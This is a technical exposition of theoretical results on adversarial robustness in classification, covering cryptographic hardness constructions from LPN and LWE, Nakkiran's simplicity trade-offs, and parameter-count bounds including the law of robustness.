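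The first step replaces H with a uniformly random matrix. Anyone who holds a matrix can use it to draw codewords, train the learner, add noise to a new input and check the learner's answer. If the learner scored 60% with the planted matrix and noticeably less with a random one, this experiment would distinguish the two kinds of matrix and break LPN. So the learner must still score about 60% when the code is random and there is no trapdoor.

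The second step replaces the noisy codeword y + ε with a random string. Since the code is now random, y + ε is an LPN sample with a secret of length 6n, so a noticeable drop in the success rate would again break LPN. After this step, class 0 consists of random strings and class 1 of random strings with every bit flipped, which are also random. The input contains no information about its class, so any classifier is right exactly half the time, which contradicts the 60%.

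In the proof, the learner is given the matrix H itself, which is at least as useful as any number of examples. With H, it can generate any number of noisy examples with correct labels. Adversarial training, the standard defence in practice, trains on perturbed examples of this kind, and the proof shows that no efficient version of it can do better than guessing on this task.

### The same proof in public-key encryption

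Degwekar and colleagues describe their hardness proof as identical to the security proof of an encryption scheme that Michael Alekhnovich published in 2003. According to *A Survey on Code-Based Cryptography* (2022), Alekhnovich's scheme was the first code-based one whose security rests only on the difficulty of decoding.

In one variant, Alice chooses a random matrix A, adds a single row xA + e, where e is sparse and secret, and publishes the code whose checks are the rows of the enlarged matrix. To send her a 0, Bob picks a random codeword and flips a few random bits. To send a 1, he sends a random string. Alice then applies e as a check, which fails half the time on a random string but rarely on a noisy codeword, because e and Bob's flips are both sparse and rarely overlap. With 19 ones each among 28,800 positions, they share a position only about 1% of the time. *A Minrank-based Encryption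 Scheme à la Alekhnovich-Regev* (2025) identifies this bias as one of the two critical elements of the scheme, and traces the recently standardised schemes HQC and ML-KEM back to Alekhnovich's work on codes and Oded Regev's on lattices.

As in the Blum-Blum-Shub task, the robust classifier corresponds to Alice and the learner to the eavesdropper. The main difference is that Bob has no reason to choose noise that corrupts his own message, so one secret check is nearly enough, and repeating the message corrects the remaining errors. An adversary who knows e can reverse the result of that check by flipping one of its positions. A robust classifier has to withstand the worst choice of flips, so Degwekar and colleagues plant n sparse checks and count how many fail.

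### How many flips each classifier tolerates

A classifier with unlimited computing time can ignore E, compare the input with every codeword and every flipped codeword, and output the class of the nearest one. The number of flips it can withstand depends on the distance between the classes.

There are about 2^(H(β)m) strings with at most βm ones, where H(β) is the entropy function from the counting argument for the Blum-Blum-Shub task. A random matrix with m/4 rows maps any one of these strings to a given result with probability 2^(−m/4). When β is below about 0.042, H(β) is below 1/4, so almost certainly no flipped codeword lies within βm flips of a codeword. The nearest-codeword rule therefore tolerates about half that distance, or 2% of the bits, which is about 600 flips for m = 28,800.

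Degwekar and colleagues give a higher figure of 10%. This holds for the task in their overview, where the code has only 2ⁿ codewords of length 8n. That code is sparser, which leaves more room between the classes, and the same count gives a tolerance of nearly 15%. But 10% is too high for the code in their formal theorem. In both versions, an unbounded classifier tolerates errors in a constant fraction of the bits, while the theorem's budget for the efficient classifier is only of order √m.

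The efficient classifier is limited by how much of the input each sparse check covers. If the adversary flips a random fraction r of the bits, a check on t positions gives the wrong result with probability

(1 − (1 − 2r)ᵗ)/2,

the same formula as for sums of noisy equations. The check is useful as long as only about one of its positions has changed, which allows on the order of m/t flips in total. With t of order √m, this is again of order √m. At a constant fraction of flips, the checks become worthless as the code grows. For n = 1.3 million, t is about 375. If 10% of the bits change, the probability that a check fails differs between the two classes by less than 10⁻³⁶, and no count over 1.3 million checks can detect that.

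Sparser checks would tolerate more flips, but they are easier to find. If each check covers a constant number t of positions, a learner can test every set of t positions in polynomial time. *k-SUM in the Sparse Regime* (2023) describes the same conflict for encryption. At a constant noise rate η, the secret check has to cover fewer than 1/η positions. Planting such a check may change the distribution of the public matrix, and the LPN assumption only covers uniformly random matrices.

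The choice of √m is a compromise between these pressures, and a stronger assumption would allow a larger budget. With t of order m^0.1, the classifier would tolerate on the order of m^0.9 flips, and known attacks would still need more than polynomial time to find the checks. Security would then rely on LPN being hard at a noise rate of about m^(−0.9) and would require far longer inputs. Ben-Sasson, Ben-Tov and colleagues (2015) point out in *On Public Key Encryption from Noisy Codewords* that even the usual binary schemes have so little randomness in their noise that attacks run in less than exponential time.

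This method cannot reach a constant fraction, and perhaps no method can. Degwekar and colleagues assume that LPN with a constant noise rate stays hard even for someone who has had unlimited time to study the code in advance, in which case no trapdoor would help.

### The lattice version

Learning with errors (LWE) replaces bits with whole numbers modulo a large q. The matrix A has n rows and m columns of random numbers, the secret s is a vector of n numbers, and the problem is to tell sA + e from a random vector. The noise e changes every coordinate, but only by a small amount. Aggarwal and colleagues note that LWE is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, whereas LPN has much weaker support of this kind.

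Degwekar and colleagues set q = n³ and m = n log₂ q + 2n. Class 0 contains the vectors sA for random s, and class 1 contains the same vectors with q/2 added to every coordinate. The adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, with values wrapping around from q − 1 to 0. Linear algebra again solves the task when the inputs are unperturbed.

The trapdoor is a matrix T of zeros and ones with AT = 0 modulo q. Its columns belong to the lattice of all integer vectors x with Ax = 0 modulo q. Most vectors in this lattice have large entries, and nobody knows how to find very short ones efficiently from A alone. Gentry, Peikert and Vaikuntanathan published a method in 2008 that generates A and T together.

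Given ỹ, the classifier computes ỹT modulo q. For class 0 the codeword part vanishes and leaves eT. Each entry of eT is a sum of at most m coordinates of e, so it is at most mε in absolute value. With ε = q/4m, every entry lies between −q/4 and q/4, and the classifier outputs 0.

For class 1, each column of T adds q/2 once for every 1 it contains. These additions cancel modulo q if the number of ones is even. If it is odd, they total q/2, which moves that entry to the opposite side of the circle, and the classifier outputs 1. The rule therefore needs at least one column with an odd number of ones, which Degwekar and colleagues leave implicit.

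The hardness proof is a step shorter than for LPN because the matrix A that comes with the trapdoor is within 2^(−O(n)) of uniform in total variation distance. Even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell it from a random matrix, so the proof needs the LWE assumption only to replace the noisy vectors with random ones. Adding q/2 to every coordinate of a random vector leaves it random, so the two classes become indistinguishable.

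Degwekar and colleagues let the adversary add Gaussian noise with standard deviation q/n², cut off at q/2n, which is larger than the budget of q/4m. Cutting the noise off at q/4m instead fixes the problem and hardly changes the distribution when n is large.

For n = 1,000, each input has about 31,900 coordinates with values from 0 to 999,999,999. The efficient classifier tolerates a change of about 7,800 in every coordinate, nearly eight standard deviations of the adversary's noise. An unbounded classifier that looks for the nearest vector of either class tolerates about 130 million, or roughly q/8. As in the binary task, the gap arises because the trapdoor adds up many coordinates along with their errors, while the exhaustive search is limited only by the distance between the classes.

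## Tasks in which every robust classifier needs far more computation

In the tasks described so far, a robust classifier is quick to run but hard to find. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, suggests that the difficulty may lie in the classifier itself. Nakkiran assumes that robust image classifiers exist, because people seem to be examples, and lists three reasons why training might fail to produce one: robust learning may need more data, it may need more computing time, or a robust classifier may have to be more complex than any model in the class that training searches. In the third case, more data and better learning algorithms won't help until the search covers a richer class.

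### A majority vote that rounding makes robust

Nakkiran's first example has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and inputs with n coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε = 1/2. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which output the sign of a weighted sum of the coordinates.

Adding up all the coordinates works very well on unchanged inputs. With n = 100,000, the sum for class +1 has a mean of 2,000 and a standard deviation of about 316, so its sign is wrong about once in eight billion inputs. Random noise does little harm. If every coordinate moves by a random amount between −1/2 and 1/2, the standard deviation only rises to 329. But an adversary who lowers every coordinate by 1/2 lowers the sum by 50,000, and the classifier then fails practically always. (Nakkiran gives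 the mean as 0.01n, but it is 0.02n, since 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. The argument still works for any ε above 0.02.)

No choice of weights avoids the problem. Against weights wᵢ, the adversary's best attack lowers the score of the correct class by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, while the average score is at most 0.02 · Σ|wᵢ|. A standard concentration bound then limits the accuracy under attack to

e^(−(ε − 0.02)²/2),

which is 89% for ε = 1/2. So every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 11%, however large n is.

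Rounding solves the problem, as in the second example by Schmidt and colleagues. A classifier that rounds every coordinate to −1 or +1 before adding them has a robust error equal to its ordinary error.

| Classifier | Ordinary error | Robust error at ε = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 49% | 49% |
| Sum of 101 coordinates | 42% | above 99.999% |
| Sum of 13,500 coordinates | 1% | practically 100% |
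| Sum of all 100,000 coordinates, rounded first | about 10⁻¹⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁰ |

The first three rows show a trade-off among linear classifiers. Reading more coordinates improves ordinary accuracy but gives the adversary more to change. Nakkiran proves that every classifier that adds up some subset of the coordinates satisfies

robust error + (ordinary error)^γ ≥ 1,

where γ depends only on ε and is about 0.16 for ε = 1/2. The proof compares two bounds for a sum of k coordinates. The ordinary error is at least 0.49ᵏ, the probability that all k are wrong, and the accuracy under attack is at most e^(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2). The first bound is very generous, so the inequality understates the trade-off. At an ordinary error of 1% it guarantees a robust error of only 52%.

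### Whether the task or the classifier causes the trade-off

Networks trained to resist attacks usually lose some accuracy on unchanged inputs. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that the ten most robust models on each of its benchmarks are 4.6 to 15.1 percentage points less accurate on these inputs than the median ordinary model. In Nakkiran's example, this kind of loss occurs because only linear classifiers are allowed. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which any classifier must lose accuracy to become robust.

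Each input has one strong coordinate, which equals the class y with probability 0.95, and d weak ones, which are Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. For d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of the weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the class with 99.87% accuracy. An adversary that can change each coordinate by up to 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak coordinate to −0.03y, which reduces this rule's accuracy to 0.13%. The strong coordinate alone gives 95% accuracy with or without this attack.

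Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with an ordinary error of δ has an accuracy under attack of at most

p/(1 − p) · δ,

or 19δ in this case. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy is therefore right on at most 19% of attacked inputs. The reason is that the weak coordinates of an attacked input from class +1 look exactly like those of an unchanged input from class −1. To get the attacked input right, a classifier has to trust the strong coordinate over the weak ones. It then makes an error on unchanged inputs of class −1 whose strong coordinate is wrong. These are a share 1 − p of their class, while the attacked inputs it gets right are a share p of theirs. Neither unlimited data nor unlimited computing time can change this.

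Which example better resembles real images depends partly on how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest pixel-wise distance between training images of different classes in four datasets. In CIFAR-10 it was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031 on changes to an image. After they removed a few duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest ratio in any dataset was 3. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a rule that picks the class with the nearest member is still right after any change smaller than r. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

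But this rule requires every possible image in each class, and the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. The measurements also do not rule out that a small change makes an image look like another class to a person. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found in a small study that about 10% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fitted their original labels, and that people also scored only around 90% on them. The task itself therefore seems to limit accuracy somewhat at this budget, but their best network reached 74%, so the remaining gap of about 16 points must have other explanations.

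Two other results fit Nakkiran's explanation. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves that with a sufficiently rich class of classifiers, the decision boundary of a robust classifier need only lie within order √ε of the most accurate one, or within order ε if that boundary is regular enough. The result does not bound how many inputs change sides. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), three networks trained on a constructed two-class problem had much simpler boundaries than robustness required, and a nearest-neighbour rule was far more robust. That paper also points out that a complicated boundary does not require a class with a large VC dimension, so learning a more complex boundary need not take more data.

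### A class that takes exponential time to compute

Rounding adds very little computation, and Nakkiran acknowledges that the first example may be unsatisfying for this reason. A second example makes the gap exponential. It uses an average-case hard function, a function g from n-bit strings to single bits that no algorithm within a given time bound computes much better than by guessing. Formally, g is (s, δ)-average-case hard if every algorithm A with running time s satisfies

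P[A(z) ≠ g(z)] ≥ δ for a uniformly random z.

The algorithms may be non-uniform, meaning that each input length may have its own program with any helpful data built in.

Almost every function has this property, so proving that such functions exist requires no unproven assumption. For n = 100, there are fewer than 2^(2³¹) circuits with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) gates. The probability that a given circuit agrees with a randomly chosen function on more than a fraction ½ + 2⁻²⁵ of the inputs is at most e^(−2⁵¹). Multiplying this by the number of circuits still gives practically zero, so almost certainly no circuit of this size agrees with a random function that often. In general, a random function is hard for time 2^(cn), for some constant c > 0, even when the algorithm needs only an exponentially small advantage over guessing.

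An input in Nakkiran's task is

(ε · g(z), z), with class g(z),

for a random string z. The first entry is a label coordinate, which an adversary with budget ε can set to 0. After that, any classifier that beats guessing computes g from z better than guessing does, which takes exponential time. If ε is below 1/2, a classifier with unlimited time can round the other coordinates to recover z, compute g(z) and make no errors at all.

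### Hiding the label among identical coordinates

In a real image, the class cannot be read from any single pixel. Nakkiran therefore gives a version in which every coordinate is uniform between 0 and 1. The coordinates come in 2n pairs and can be pictured as positions on a circle of circumference 1. The first position in each pair is random. In the first n pairs, the second position is 2ε ahead of the first if g(z) = 1 and equal to it if g(z) = 0. Each of the other n pairs encodes one bit of z, with the second position half a circle ahead of the first if the bit is 1.

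For ε = 0.1, the simple classifier answers 1 if at least one of the first n pairs is 0.2 or more apart. Random noise of up to 0.1 per coordinate can never push the pairs of a class-0 input that far apart, except with probability 0. In class 1, each pair ends up at least 0.2 apart with probability 1/2, so all n pairs fall short with probability only 2⁻ⁿ. (The rule has to use distance around the circle. Nakkiran's formula takes a difference modulo 1, which turns a small negative difference into a number near 1.)

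When g(z) = 1, the adversary moves the two positions of each of the first n pairs towards each other by 0.1. The positions in each pair then coincide in both classes, so these pairs contain no information about the class. The pairs that encode z remain readable, because the adversary can change a gap by at most 0.2, which is too little to confuse a gap of 0 with one of 0.5. For any ε below 1/8, the task therefore has a simple classifier that withstands random noise, but every robust classifier has to compute g.

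Nakkiran thinks natural data are unlikely to contain a function this difficult, and suggests one that is hard only for networks of a given size. Chen, Santhanam and Srinivasan (2018) give explicit examples in *Average-Case Lower Bounds and Satisfiability Algorithms for Small Threshold Circuits*. For every depth d there is a constant c > 0 such that threshold circuits of depth d with at most n^(1+c) connections agree with parity on at most a fraction ½ + n^(−c) of inputs. If g is parity, reading one coordinate is enough for ordinary accuracy, but no circuit within these limits is robust. A depth-2 circuit with on the order of n² connections can be robust because it can compute parity. This gap is much smaller than an exponential one, but it is more plausible for images, which people classify robustly and quickly.

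### Larger budgets and data that a computer can generate

Degwekar and colleagues, whose paper incorporates Nakkiran's, combine average-case hardness with an error-correcting code. They take their task based on a pseudorandom function and put g in its place:

D₀: (0, C(x, g(x))),

D₁: (1, C(x, 1 − g(x))).

The robust classifier works as before and still tolerates m/8 bit flips, but it now needs unlimited time because it has to compute g(x). Once the adversary has set the first bit to 0, no polynomial-time classifier does noticeably better than guessing, since one that did could also predict g. The result needs no cryptographic assumption and also holds for narrower notions of efficiency. It requires only a function that is average-case hard for the "efficient" class and computable outside it.

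In this task, generating an example requires computing g(x), so an efficient process cannot produce the data. Degwekar and colleagues remove this limitation with a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings onto themselves without collisions. They also use a hard-core bit b, which is easy to compute from x but impossible to predict efficiently from f(x). The classes become

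D₀: (0, C(f(x), b(x))),

D₁: (1, C(f(x), 1 − b(x))).

Anyone can generate examples by picking x first. A robust classifier is given only f(x) and must find b(x), which it can do by trying every x. Because f has no collisions, f(x) determines b(x), so no string belongs to both classes.

A candidate for f is exponentiation modulo a prime. With the prime 11 and base 2, x = 6 gives 2⁶ = 64, which leaves remainder 9. A suitable hard-core bit is whether x is greater than 5. For large primes, nobody knows an efficient way to recover this bit from the remainder. Generating the data efficiently relies on a cryptographic assumption somewhat stronger than the existence of one-way functions.

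### How this differs from hardness of learning

The same construction would not rule out an efficient robust classifier if f were squaring modulo N = pq, restricted to the squares. A classifier with the factors p and q built in could quickly compute the root and its parity. The task would then belong to World 4, where an efficient robust classifier exists but a learner cannot find it, rather than World 2, where no such classifier exists.

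The formal definition of World 2 requires one efficient adversary to defeat every polynomial-size classifier, including those with arbitrary secret information built in. In World 4, the adversary must defeat only the classifiers that efficient learners output on a task drawn at random from a family, and some efficient classifier may still succeed on each task. A single, fully known pair of distributions can therefore be in World 2, whereas hardness of learning requires a family. If no efficient robust classifier exists, no efficient learner can output one, but the pseudorandom-function task shows that the converse is false.

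The two situations also differ in when the heavy computation is needed. In World 4, one very long training run, or help from someone with the key, would produce a classifier that then needs little computation per input, whereas in World 2 every new input requires a long computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that attacks on AI models succeeded less often on unambiguous tasks when the models spent more computation on each answer. This fits the idea that robustness requires more computation at the time of use, but extra computation also improves these models in general, and the experiments do not show that a robust model needing less computation is impossible.

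### Noisy codewords without a useful trapdoor

The tasks based on g and f all rely on a label coordinate. Degwekar and colleagues also give a World 2 task without one. Like their task based on learning parity with noise (LPN), it uses codewords and flipped codewords, but the code is completely random, with no planted checks, and has 2ⁿ codewords of length m = 8n. Gaussian elimination again makes it possible to classify clean inputs and to learn to generate new ones.

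The proof needs a stronger form of the LPN assumption, called LPN with preprocessing. An algorithm with unlimited time may first analyze the code and produce advice of polynomial length. The assumption is that, even with this advice, no efficient algorithm can distinguish noisy codewords from random strings when the noise flips a constant fraction of the bits.

An efficient robust classifier would have a description of polynomial length, so the unlimited algorithm could search for the best one and pass it on as advice. By the assumption, even this classifier behaves almost identically on noisy codewords and on random strings. As in the earlier proof, the same holds for noisy flipped codewords, so the classifier cannot separate the classes.

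The task is in World 2 only if a classifier with unlimited time can succeed, which depends on the noise level. In the formal theorem, the adversary flips 2n − 1 random positions and has a budget of 2n, or 0.25m. By the earlier count for a code with 2ⁿ codewords, robust classification is possible only up to about 0.147m flips, half the distance between a codeword and the nearest flipped codeword. At the theorem's budget, every classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2, even with unlimited time. For m = 28,800, the budget is 7,200 flips and the limit is about 4,200.

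The stated budget is too large only for worst-case changes. Against the random flips in the proof, a classifier with unlimited time succeeds, because the original codeword, 0.25m flips away, is almost always still the nearest. Reducing the budget to 0.1m flips, the figure in Degwekar and colleagues' overview, brings it within the limit, and the assumption also covers that noise level. The task then has a robust classifier but no efficient one. Their lattice version needs no correction, since its budget of q/10 per coordinate is below the limit of roughly q/8.

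*Decoding Balanced Linear Codes With Preprocessing* (Bogdanov, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) shows that advice helps somewhat. Given a list of sparse checks as advice, the paper's algorithm raises the noise rate that a polynomial-time method can handle from about log n/n to about (log n)²/n. For n equal to a million, the higher rate is a few hundredths of a percent, ignoring constants, while the task needs 10%. The algorithm also requires every nonzero codeword to have close to half ones, which is typical of codes much longer than 8n.

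Bogdanov and colleagues prove that for most codes, no method that counts failed checks from a polynomial-size list can tolerate a substantially higher noise rate. The efficient classifier for the planted code is such a method, and it tolerates more noise only because sparse checks were deliberately built into the code. Current techniques in complexity theory cannot rule out that other methods do better on a random code.

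## How much larger a neural network must be to be robust

One measure of a neural network's complexity is its number of parameters (weights and biases). How many it needs to be robust depends on which inputs it must classify correctly. About √N parameters can be enough to fit N training points, and about Nd can be enough to fit them robustly, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. Robustness on new inputs can require a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d. Most of these results are about ReLU networks, in which each unit outputs max(0, t) for a weighted sum t of its inputs.

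### Fitting the training points robustly

A network can fit N points with far fewer than N parameters because a single weight can store many labels. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) describes a network that maps the points to a line and cuts the line into blocks. It stores the labels of each block in the binary digits of one number, and later layers read out the digits that belong to the input. For a million points, this takes about a thousand weights with about a thousand digits each, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The method works for every labelling if d is fixed and the points are not too close together. If the distances between points can be exponentially small in N, a network needs at least order N parameters.

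A robust fit must also correctly classify every point within the budget ε of a training point. Let 2r be the smallest distance between two training points of different classes. The robustness ratio ρ = ε/r must be below 1, or the balls of radius ε around the two closest such points would touch or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured pixel-wise distances in CIFAR-10 that give a ratio of about 0.29 at the usual budget.

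Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that order Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for a robust fit when ρ is below 1/2. One way to build a network of this size, used by Li and Li (2023) in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, is to place a bump on each of the N training points. Each bump equals the point's label within distance ε of the point and 0 farther away. Its centre has d coordinates, so N bumps take about Nd parameters.

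Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, give bounds for every ratio between 0 and 1. Apart from logarithmic factors and about d weights for reading the input, the following numbers of parameters are enough, up to constants:

- √N, if ρ ≤ 1/(5N√d);
- N · d^(1/4) · √ρ, if ρ is between 1/(5N√d) and 1/(5√d);
- N · d² · ρ⁴, if ρ is larger.

In the other direction, some datasets require at least order

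(ρ² · min(N, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √N

parameters. For N = 10,000 points in d = 100 dimensions, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are:

| ρ | Some datasets need | Enough for every dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.01 | 200 | 3,300 |
| 0.5 | 2,700 | 6.3 million |
| 0.9 | 8,400 | 66 million |

The figure of 6.3 million exceeds Nd, which is one million here. This does not contradict the result of Li and colleagues, because they count only nonzero weights, while Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices.

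The bounds agree when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d), so robustness up to that radius requires essentially no extra parameters. The network projects the points to about log N dimensions, divides the projected space into cells so that each ball lies inside one cell, and stores the cells' labels in binary digits as before. All N balls have to avoid the cell walls at once, so the permitted radius shrinks as N grows. In the example the limit is ρ = 0.000002, which covers only minute changes to the input.

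In the middle regime, some balls cross the cell walls, and the network may be wrong on a fraction of a ball's volume, though this fraction can be made arbitrarily small. An adversary could search for the points where the network is wrong, so the bound covers random changes but not worst-case ones. Kim and colleagues can remove the errors only by adding units whose output jumps from one value to another. ReLU networks cannot reproduce these jumps exactly because their output is continuous.

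For larger ratios, the lower bound comes mainly from the first layer. Suppose one class consists of the origin and the other of the d unit vectors along the axes, so that r = 1/2. If the first layer has m < d units, there are at least d − m independent directions in which an input can move without changing the layer's output. The space spanned by these directions comes within √(m/d) of at least one of the unit vectors. If ρ is greater than √(m/d), an adversary can make the first layer's output the same for this vector and the origin by moving each by at most ρ/2. A robust network therefore needs at least ρ²d units in its first layer, each with d weights. For d = 100 and ρ = 0.5, that is 25 units and 2,500 weights.

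A first layer of about this width is also enough. Projecting the data to m dimensions multiplies the distances between data points by about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged, so the balls stay apart if m is a large enough multiple of ρ²d. The required width is therefore known up to logarithmic factors when N exceeds d. The total number of parameters is not known this precisely, and at ρ = 0.5 the two bounds in the example differ by a factor of about 2,300.

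### Robustness on new inputs

A network that fits the training points robustly may not be robust on inputs far from them. Li and colleagues prove that robustness on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters even if a linear classifier makes no errors on unchanged inputs and the two classes are at least 2r apart.

Their hard task starts from a grid with K = ⌊1/2r⌋ values in each of d − 1 coordinates. A rule φ assigns a class, +1 or −1, to each of the K^(d−1) grid positions. The last coordinate of every point is ½ + tφ, where t is tiny. Points of different classes occupy different grid positions, so they are at least 1/K ≥ 2r apart. A linear classifier only has to check whether the last coordinate exceeds ½.

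The last coordinate therefore encodes the label, but an adversary can set it to ½ with a change of size t. The network must then compute φ from the grid position. Since φ can be any rule, networks with M parameters can be robust for every φ only if they can produce nearly all 2^(K^(d−1)) labellings of the grid.

The VC dimension limits how many labellings a network can produce, and for a ReLU network it is at most of order the square of the number of parameters. The networks for different rules may have different layouts, so Li and colleagues embed them all in one network with order M³ parameters. The VC dimension of this larger network is at most of order M⁶, and it has to be at least of order K^(d−1). Solving for M gives at least order

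K^((d−1)/6)

parameters. For r = 0.05 and d = 101, the grid has 10¹⁰⁰ positions and the bound is about 5 × 10¹⁶ parameters, ignoring constants. Allowing the network to be wrong on 10% of the grid changes only the constant. The theorem holds for any budget below r, for any distribution that does not heavily underweight parts of the data, and for any type of model whose VC dimension is polynomial in its number of parameters. A number of parameters exponential in d is also always enough, because a network of that size can approximate a function that compares an input's distances to the two classes.

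Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low accuracy under attack because of limited expressive power, not poor algorithms. Their theorem is weak evidence for this because the hard rule is arbitrary. The counting argument shows that some rules need huge networks, but it does not identify one or give any reason to think natural classes follow such a rule. A random φ is also impossible to learn from few examples, since the training data contain no information about the class of an attacked input at a new grid position, so the task does not show that size alone is the obstacle. Nakkiran's tasks isolate computational difficulty better because the function is fixed and the learner can know it in advance.

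Real images probably vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues show that the required size is exponential in roughly k instead of d. Their upper bound has an exponent of order k log d, but it considers only changes that keep the input on the surface, which an attacker need not do. The lower bound is of order

(2r · √(d/k))^(−k/2).

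Ignoring constants, this comes to about 5,700 parameters at r = 0.01 and 2 at r = 0.05 for MNIST, which has 784 pixels and about 10 intrinsic dimensions. Exponential growth in k is therefore compatible with quite small networks.

### The law of robustness

The grid argument relies on a worst-case labelling. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) instead study networks that fit random noise in their training labels. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, they measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. A perturbation of size at most ε can therefore change the output by at most Lε.

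Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average squared error that remains even for the best possible predictor. If a function with p parameters has a mean squared error of at most σ² − α on N random training points, then with high probability

L ≥ order (α/σ) · √(Nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound holds for all functions in the class at once. Inputs here have length about 1, so a function with a constant L needs about Nd parameters, d times as many as the N equations it has to satisfy.

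The proof first asks how likely it is that one fixed function fits the data. Take N = 10,000 inputs from a Gaussian distribution in d = 1,000 dimensions, scaled to length about 1, with half of the labels +1 and half −1 at random. A function with L = 2 is almost constant on such inputs. The probability that its value differs from its mean by at least 1 is at most

2e^(−d/(2L²)) = 2e^(−125).

At least one of the values +1 and −1 is that far from the mean, and the function has to reach it at 5,000 independent points. The probability of a perfect fit is therefore below e^(−621,000).

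A class of functions needs at least about e^(621,000) members to have a reasonable chance of containing one that fits. If each parameter is a 16-bit number, p parameters describe at most 2^(16p) functions, so p must be at least about 56,000. For real-valued parameters, the proof rounds them to a fine grid, which adds the logarithmic factor. In general, the logarithm of the number of functions must be of order Nd/L².

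The bound has the right order. Gaussian inputs in high dimensions are almost always more than 1 apart, so a sum of bumps, one centered on each input and falling from ±1 to 0 over a distance of 1/2, fits all the labels with L = 2. Specifying the bumps takes N(d + 1) numbers, or about 10 million in the example. Bubeck and Sellke obtain the rest of the trade-off by first projecting the data to p/N dimensions, which works as long as p/N is at least of order log N.

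### What the law assumes

The law assumes noisy labels. Without noise, a small class of functions might contain a smooth one that fits the data perfectly, such as a linear classifier for two widely separated clouds of points. The law also applies only when the training error is below the noise level, so stopping training earlier could avoid its conclusion, as Bubeck and Sellke point out.

The law also requires a bound on the size of the weights, because a single enormous number could encode which function to use. Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks that violate the law with one adjustable parameter, of size up to 2^(2^d). *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) removes this restriction for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units. With m units, L is at least of order √(N/m), up to one logarithmic factor. Each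 ReLU unit bends the function along a hyperplane, and bends along different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with a small L therefore has no sharp bends and can be rewritten with bounded weights. Shmalo also shows that two units per data point are enough for a smooth fit when the points are well separated, by constructing a network with 2N units and L below 5.

The "isoperimetry" in Bubeck and Sellke's title is the property that made the function in the example almost constant. Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions on spheres have it. A mixture of such distributions may not, because a smooth function can take different values on separate components. The law still holds for mixtures if the number of components is limited. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proves that L is at least of order √(N/p) for any distribution on a bounded region,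 isoperimetric or not. This bound does not depend on d, so it does not show that a robust network needs more than about N parameters. A second bound, of order N^(1/d), holds for networks of any size but is useful only in low dimensions. For 60,000 points, ignoring constants, it is about 2 when d = 15 and 1.01 when d = 784.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, considers distributions with exponential tails, which are heavier than Gaussian ones. The original bound on L still holds if the number of parameters p, times a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61N. For larger networks, the bound weakens to order √d · N/p, up to the same factor, and a constant L then requires only about N√d parameters. With d = 1,000, that is about 32 parameters per example instead of 1,000. Peter proves that some distributions allow smoother fits than the original law would, although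 the proof covers only extremely large networks. The requirement of Nd parameters therefore depends on how concentrated the data are.

### From smooth functions to robust classifiers

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, because dividing a network's output score by 1,000 also divides L by 1,000 without changing any answers. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average distance from an input to the nearest point with a different answer. Suppose a finite class contains e^p classifiers, with p at least N, and one of them has a training error well below the lowest error that any member of the class achieves on new data. Under isoperimetry and mild conditions on the classifiers, that classifier's average distance is at most of order √(p/(Nd)), apart from a term of order 1/√d. A constant average distance again requires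 p to be about Nd. In the paper's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the average distance grew with the width of the network.

The step from a smooth fit to robustness on new inputs is harder, and Bubeck and Sellke call it a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, show that for a network that fits below the noise level, the squared error under attack is higher on new data than on the training data by at least

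σ² − (√(σ² − α) + Lε)².

At ε = 0 this equals α, the amount by which the network has fitted the noise. The gap therefore exists even without an adversary, so the result does not explain why attacks make new inputs harder to classify.

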